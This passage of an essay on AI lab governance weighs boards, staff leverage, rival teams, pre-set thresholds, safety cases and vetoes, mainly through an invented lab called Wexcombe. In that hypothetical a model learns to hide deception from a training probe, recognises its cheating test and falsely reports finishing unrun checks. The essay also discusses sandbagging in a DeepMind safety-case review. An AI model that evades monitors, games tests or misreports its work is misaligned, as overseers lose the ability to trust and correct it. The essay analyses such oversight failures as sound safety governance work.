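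People had financial reasons to want the work to continue. OceanGate spent passengers' fees, which were as high as $250,000 each, as they came in, so it could not afford refunds if it canceled a season. Rush advanced the company $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023. OpenAI employees expected to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. Many of them probably also admired him or resented a board that wouldn't explain itself, so their letter supporting Altman doesn't prove that they cared mainly about money. But a board planning to overrule a leader should assume that most of the people it needs will lose something if it succeeds.

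OpenAI's directors also had not settled on a successor. They made Murati interim chief executive, but she soon joined the effort to bring Altman back, and within days they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Dario Amodei would take over, according to *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025). A merger would have been slow, and employees had to decide that weekend whether to stay. A respected deputy who had agreed beforehand to run the company might have persuaded enough of them to stay.

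OceanGate would have been even harder to run without its founder, Rush, who was its chief pilot and was lending it the money to survive. A lab built around one scientist has a similar problem. Its directors might conclude that the leader is wrong about a model and still vote to go ahead, because they think the company would collapse if the leader left. That is another reason to give directors a veto over individual releases, like the one OpenAI's safety committee now has.

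### Staff leverage when AI does the research

OpenAI's employees could reverse their board's decision by threatening to quit, because the company was nearly worthless without them. Researchers who think a model is unsafe could make the same threat to their leader. They would have to act together, because a lab can replace one engineer who objects but would struggle to train its next model if half the research staff refused to work on it.

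The threat of staff walking out is probably getting weaker. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Neither figure measures bargaining power, and Anthropic does not claim that its staff have lost any. But if AI can do more of the work, a lab will presumably lose less when people leave, and its leader will have less reason to listen to them.

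Automation could give some employees more leverage, at least for a while. If Claude does most of the routine work, the few people who choose its tasks and check its results may become harder to replace. Anthropic might then depend on fifty people instead of five hundred, and each of the fifty could bargain harder. They would lose that advantage once the models could choose and check the work themselves. Sutskever and Brockman made a related point in their 2017 letter to Musk, arguing that their ability to leave would matter less once the company was on track to build AGI.

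Automation also means fewer people see what a lab is doing. Nissen knew about the first hull's problems because Rush needed an engineer to analyze the data, and a pilot found the crack because somebody had to inspect the submersible by hand. A leader who can ask an AI system to run an experiment and write up the results may never have to show them to a person who might object. Labs could compensate by keeping complete records of what their AI systems do and giving reviewers outside the leader's control the right to read them.

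If employees had less leverage, directors who wanted to dismiss a popular chief executive would have less to fear from a mass resignation than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. But they would have to act themselves, because employees could no longer force the lab to stop over a danger the directors had missed.

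## Which checks would catch which mistakes: a worked case

Wexcombe is an invented AI lab with 300 staff. Its chief executive, Holm, also leads its research. Three of its five directors are independent. Holm sincerely believes she has found a training method that makes models honest, and she wants to use it on a model ten times larger than any Wexcombe has trained. A rival is about two months from releasing something similar.

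The method uses a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model is being deceptive. Training penalizes the model whenever the probe detects deception. A model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by learning to deceive in a way the probe can't detect. In this story, small models become honest and large ones learn to hide their deception, but nobody at Wexcombe knows that.

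The evidence so far is mixed. The probe now flags 0.1 percent of answers, down from 4 percent. In a separate exercise, Wexcombe gave its models a chance to cheat on programming tasks. The method almost eliminated cheating in the smallest model but barely changed it in the largest. Holm thinks the exercise was badly designed, and she could be right.

### Choosing the method

Holm's likely mistake at this point is to stop looking for other explanations too early. She invented the method, many of her researchers joined to work on it, and she decides who gets computing power. Anyone who wants to check whether the models are hiding something has to ask her for computing power, even though she considers the question settled.

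A rival research team could catch the mistake if it had its own computing budget. Suppose that each year the board reserves 5 percent of Wexcombe's experimental computing for a team of eight, and Holm can't take it back. The team trains a model with her method, then builds a new probe that wasn't used in the training. If the new probe finds deception that the original misses, the model has probably learned to hide it from the original.

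There is little direct research on rival teams inside AI labs, so the case for them rests mostly on analogies, such as the bias that grant reviewers show toward their own field. The team might also favor a method of its own, and 5 percent of the computing may not be enough to train a model large enough to show the problem. Wexcombe's largest existing model shows a faint sign of it, so I think the team would have a fair chance of catching it here, but it would miss a flaw that appeared only at full size.

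### Choosing the tests

Holm proposes to judge the next model mainly by the probe, because it gives the most precise numbers. But the method trains models to satisfy the probe, so a good score is almost guaranteed.

Adding more tests helps only if Holm can't decide afterward which ones count. Suppose Wexcombe runs six tests, and an unsafe model has an independent 20 percent chance of passing each one. The chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74 percent. Even an honest leader who waits for the scores before deciding which test is most meaningful will usually find some support for calling the model safe.

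The remedy is to set thresholds in advance. Before training a trial model three times larger than its predecessors, Wexcombe writes down which tests it will run, how many attempts the model gets and which result would stop the work. The rival team chooses one of the tests. The trial model will get 1,000 chances to cheat when nobody seems to be watching, and if it cheats more than twice, the scale-up stops.

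*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to turning safety arguments into hard standards, because a good safety argument should change as people learn more about the system. Wexcombe can allow for that by letting Holm propose a new threshold at any time before the results arrive. Afterward, only the independent directors can change it, and they have to record why. A fixed threshold still won't make up for a badly chosen test, so Holm shouldn't choose all the tests.

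### Reading the results

The trial model cheats 7 times in 1,000. If its true rate were 2 in 1,000, it would cheat 7 or more times in only about one of every 220 such trials. Holm's team rereads the seven transcripts and finds innocent explanations for five of them, mostly ambiguous instructions. Some of these explanations may be correct. But nobody rereads the other 993 transcripts, where the grading software could have missed some cheating, so the review can lower the count but not raise it.

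Holm also takes comfort from the probe, which found almost nothing. Suppose she was 80 percent sure of her method before the trial. If an honest model would get a clean reading 95 percent of the time and a hiding model 90 percent of the time, a clean reading should raise her confidence only to 81 percent. The cheating test separates the two possibilities much better. If 95 percent of honest models would pass it but only 30 percent of hiding ones, the failure alone should cut her confidence from 80 percent to 22 percent. These numbers are guesses, but writing them down would force Holm to consider how much a clean reading should change her confidence.

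A safety case, or structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, is meant to raise that kind of question. Feakins and colleagues trace the formal idea to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and it has since spread to fields such as car making and health care. The writer states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. At Wexcombe, the main claim is that the full-size model won't deceive people in ways that cause serious harm. It depends on two smaller claims: that the method removed deception from the trial model, and that it will do the same at full size. Setting out the argument this way shows that the second claim has almost no evidence behind it.

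Holm's staff would write the case, so somebody else has to challenge it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows what an external review can achieve. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and some awareness of its own situation to do this, and that tests suggested Gemini lacked them.

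Six outside reviewers, each working about one day a week for three months, set out to show that Gemini was unsafe. They questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. The reviewers also judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had no proof that the model hadn't deliberately underperformed.

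The review by Barrett and colleagues shows that a few part-time critics can find serious gaps in a careful argument. It doesn't show that DeepMind made a bad decision, because the reviewers had little contact with the company and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on a release. They also recommend that a safety case explain what behavior would invalidate it, which is close to a threshold fixed in advance.

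Safety cases can also fail because people write them to justify a decision already made, which engineers call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues think AI labs risk this because they tend to write the argument after development, when they should start it with the design. An aircraft is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its development, and the absence of a crash during testing is only part of the evidence. Holm's staff should therefore have started their safety case when she chose the method.

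The writers also decide what the report includes. Dario Amodei said of Anthropic's own reports in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Reviewers at Wexcombe therefore need the raw transcripts, including the 993 that nobody reread.

When Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models in 2025, it included criticism from METR and from an internal stress-testing team. The report's writers agreed with most of the criticism but rejected some, and published without waiting for consensus. METR had seen an unredacted draft of the internal team's review, which is a good way to keep internal objections from getting lost. A report can be published with disagreements unresolved, but before Wexcombe trains a larger model, somebody has to decide which objections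 Holm must answer.

### Assigned critics and real ones

Holm might offer to appoint a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the plan. Experiments suggest that this is better than nothing but worse than finding someone who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of an early experiment by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and three graduate students. Participants at separate computers discussed how much compensation an injured person should get, and all of them favored a low figure. Scripted messages then made it seem that one member wanted a high figure. Some participants understood this to be the member's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. People who faced a real dissenter thought about both sides, but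 people who faced a devil's advocate came up with more reasons why they had been right.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one the group knew agreed with the assigned position, one they knew disagreed with it, and one whose view they didn't know. Only the real dissenter led people to propose more and better solutions to a management problem. Even the advocate known to agree with the position had no significant effect, perhaps because people don't expect to change the mind of someone who is playing a part.

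Both experiments measured thoughts and ideas rather than whether a group avoided a serious mistake, and the participants' careers didn't depend on the answer. But *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) found something similar among 201 employees and managers working in groups of three. Groups whose members already disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported the option they favored. Real disagreement reduced that bias more than a devil's advocate did.

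Other studies report more favorable results for devil's advocates. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report that earlier research had found them better than relying on expert advice without conflict. *Uncovering hidden profiles* studied teams whose members each held different pieces of the relevant information. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) warn that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict grows more intense.

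*The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) reports the experiment closest to Holm's situation. Groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options, to test whether they would keep backing a losing one. They did so less when their members had disagreed from the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. So Wexcombe should choose reviewers who already doubt the method, then give them a formal part in the decision.

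If Wexcombe pays people to find flaws, Holm can tell herself that they object for the money. Wexcombe could reduce this problem by rewarding only flaws that somebody else confirms. It should also ask each reviewer whether they personally would train the larger model, with no reward for either answer.

### Approving the scale-up

Holm still wants to go ahead. She has an answer to every objection, and she thinks that if Wexcombe waits, a less careful company will get there first. The likely mistake is to settle the dispute in her favor because she is confident.

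Wexcombe's head of safety, whom only the independent directors can appoint or dismiss, vetoes the scale-up because the trial model failed the cheating test. Holm can override the veto only if two of the three independent directors agree and sign a record before training starts. The record includes the evidence against the plan, their reasons for setting it aside, and a prediction of what will happen if Holm is right. Holm predicts that the full-size model will cheat fewer than 2 times in 1,000.

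Rohan Sharma, the governance specialist who wrote about Anthropic's share sale in October 2026, has three tests for an arrangement like this. They cover the authority to pause, the money to sustain a pause, and the consequences for bypassing one.

On authority, Sharma wants a company to specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. Companies often leave the condition for resuming vague. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, for the second time in three months, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI may have had stricter criteria internally. Holm is already confident, so a condition like the one OpenAI stated wouldn't delay her. Wexcombe's rule requires a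 new trial model to pass the cheating test and a check with a fresh probe.

A pause would strain Wexcombe's finances. The company has $600 million in cash and spends $80 million a month more than it earns. A 90-day delay, the length Sharma suggests as a stress test, would cost $240 million, which Wexcombe can afford. But an investor has promised another $400 million only if the model is out by June, and Wexcombe would miss that deadline. After the pause, it would have enough cash for four and a half months. A director looking at that figure might talk herself into believing the five innocent explanations. Wexcombe should have negotiated a clause in advance that extends the investor's deadline during a safety pause.

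Anthropic's recent delay is an example of a well-funded pause. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Days earlier, Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its initial public offering (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). OpenAI likewise shifted resources toward safety during its first pause (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). As far as outsiders know, the leaders of both companies wanted to pause, so neither case tested a veto.

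Money can't stop a rival. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Wexcombe would probably lose the lead during its 90 days. But Holm's argument that the world is better off if Wexcombe wins depends on Wexcombe's model being the safer one, and the failed test puts that in doubt.

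In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a more limited pause. The company moves its researchers to alignment and product work, then resumes training if its example doesn't persuade others to stop. The product work would bring Wexcombe some revenue. Irving concedes that conditional promises require companies to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals, which they tend not to do. A more basic objection for Wexcombe is that a rival's refusal to stop wouldn't make Holm's model more honest. Resuming training because rivals haven't stopped makes more sense for a pause meant to slow the whole industry than for one meant to fix a particular model.

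Finally, there have to be consequences. Suppose Holm starts the full-size run on a Friday evening and calls it an engineering test. Sharma would have the matter go promptly to the responsible board committee, with a plan to correct it and clear penalties for an unauthorized override. The directors may not dare to dismiss a founder the lab depends on, as OpenAI's experience suggests. A smaller penalty is more credible, such as requiring a director's signature before Holm can start any large run. Better still, the computing cluster could require two people's approval for every run above a set size, so that she would need someone else's help to break the rules.

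In this story, two directors accept Holm's explanations, sign the record and let the training go ahead, so the veto delays the mistake but doesn't prevent it.

### After the release

The full-size model cheats only once in 1,000 chances, because it has learned to recognize the test. Wexcombe releases it. A month later an engineer notices that on three overnight jobs, with nobody watching, the model reported finishing checks it had never run. Holm calls these ordinary bugs. She has seen many bugs, her product is popular, and her theory implies that the model is honest, so she is likely to treat a warning as routine, much as NASA's managers did with foam strikes.

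A dissent channel to the independent directors could catch this mistake. The engineer doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous or accuse Holm of anything. The directors already have a written prediction of fewer than 2 cases in 1,000, so they can ask the head of safety to search the records of 10,000 unattended jobs. If the search finds 40 cases, that is at least twice the rate Holm predicted, which gives the directors who accepted her explanations a reason to change their minds regardless of whom they trust. They can then restrict the model while the rival team investigates. Without the recorded override, they could only compare three odd incidents with what they vaguely remembered from a meeting.

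The search should start before the public release, because Wexcombe's own researchers will want to use the model at once. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei has said Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. At Wexcombe, such a wait would help only if somebody spent the two weeks searching, because the engineer took a month to notice anything and did so by luck.

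### A lab of forty people

A lab with a few dozen staff can't copy all of this, but it can have a version of each check.

| Check | Version for about 40 people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rival research team | Two researchers with guaranteed computing time, or a university group paid in advance | Can't afford to test large models |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | One page, sent to a director before the tests | Holm's equivalent may choose all the tests |
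| Reviewed safety case | Ten pages, with reviewers from outside | Outsiders need access to confidential results |
| Veto with recorded overrides | A technically trained independent director and a signed log | That director may be a friend or an investor |
| Dissent channel | A director who talks privately with every researcher each quarter | Little anonymity |

Thresholds and recorded overrides are the best place to start because they take an afternoon and need no extra staff. An outside review also takes less work than it sounds. The review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months, less than 1 percent of what 40 people work in a year. The rival team is the hardest check to scale down, because two people in daily contact with the founder will find it difficult to stay rivals.

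An anonymous channel won't work well at this size, because any technical detail will identify the sender. Routine conversations with a director are better. If everyone at the lab honestly agrees, the lab would be wise to hire a skeptic. Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so even one challenger frees the others, whether or not the challenger is right.

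### What would get past every check

Suppose that Holm, the rival team and the outside reviewers all assume that deception leaves a trace in a model's internal activity that a good enough probe can find. If a large model can deceive without leaving one, the fresh probe will find nothing, the thresholds will measure the wrong thing, and the safety case will cite papers that make the same assumption. The engineer may never see a strange job. This is the extreme case of the weakness in the two-reviewer model, because every reviewer misses the same flaw.

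People from other fields can sometimes spot such an assumption. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case included safety engineering specialists, who had often seen ordinary failures cause disasters and so doubted that severe harm required stealth. But the team wrote that the gaps they found reflected the state of the whole field. They argued that observing a model's behavior in tests doesn't give enough assurance on its own for a decision this serious. If nobody knows how to get that assurance, a lab can't solve the problem by hiring another reviewer.

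The checks would miss some other mistakes. A flaw might appear only at full size, or too rarely for any affordable test to reveal it. Harm might also build up over years without anyone connecting it to the model. Wexcombe can only limit the damage from such mistakes. It could train a model three times larger instead of ten times larger, keep the new model away from the lab's security systems, and make sure it can still withdraw the model after customers come to depend on it.
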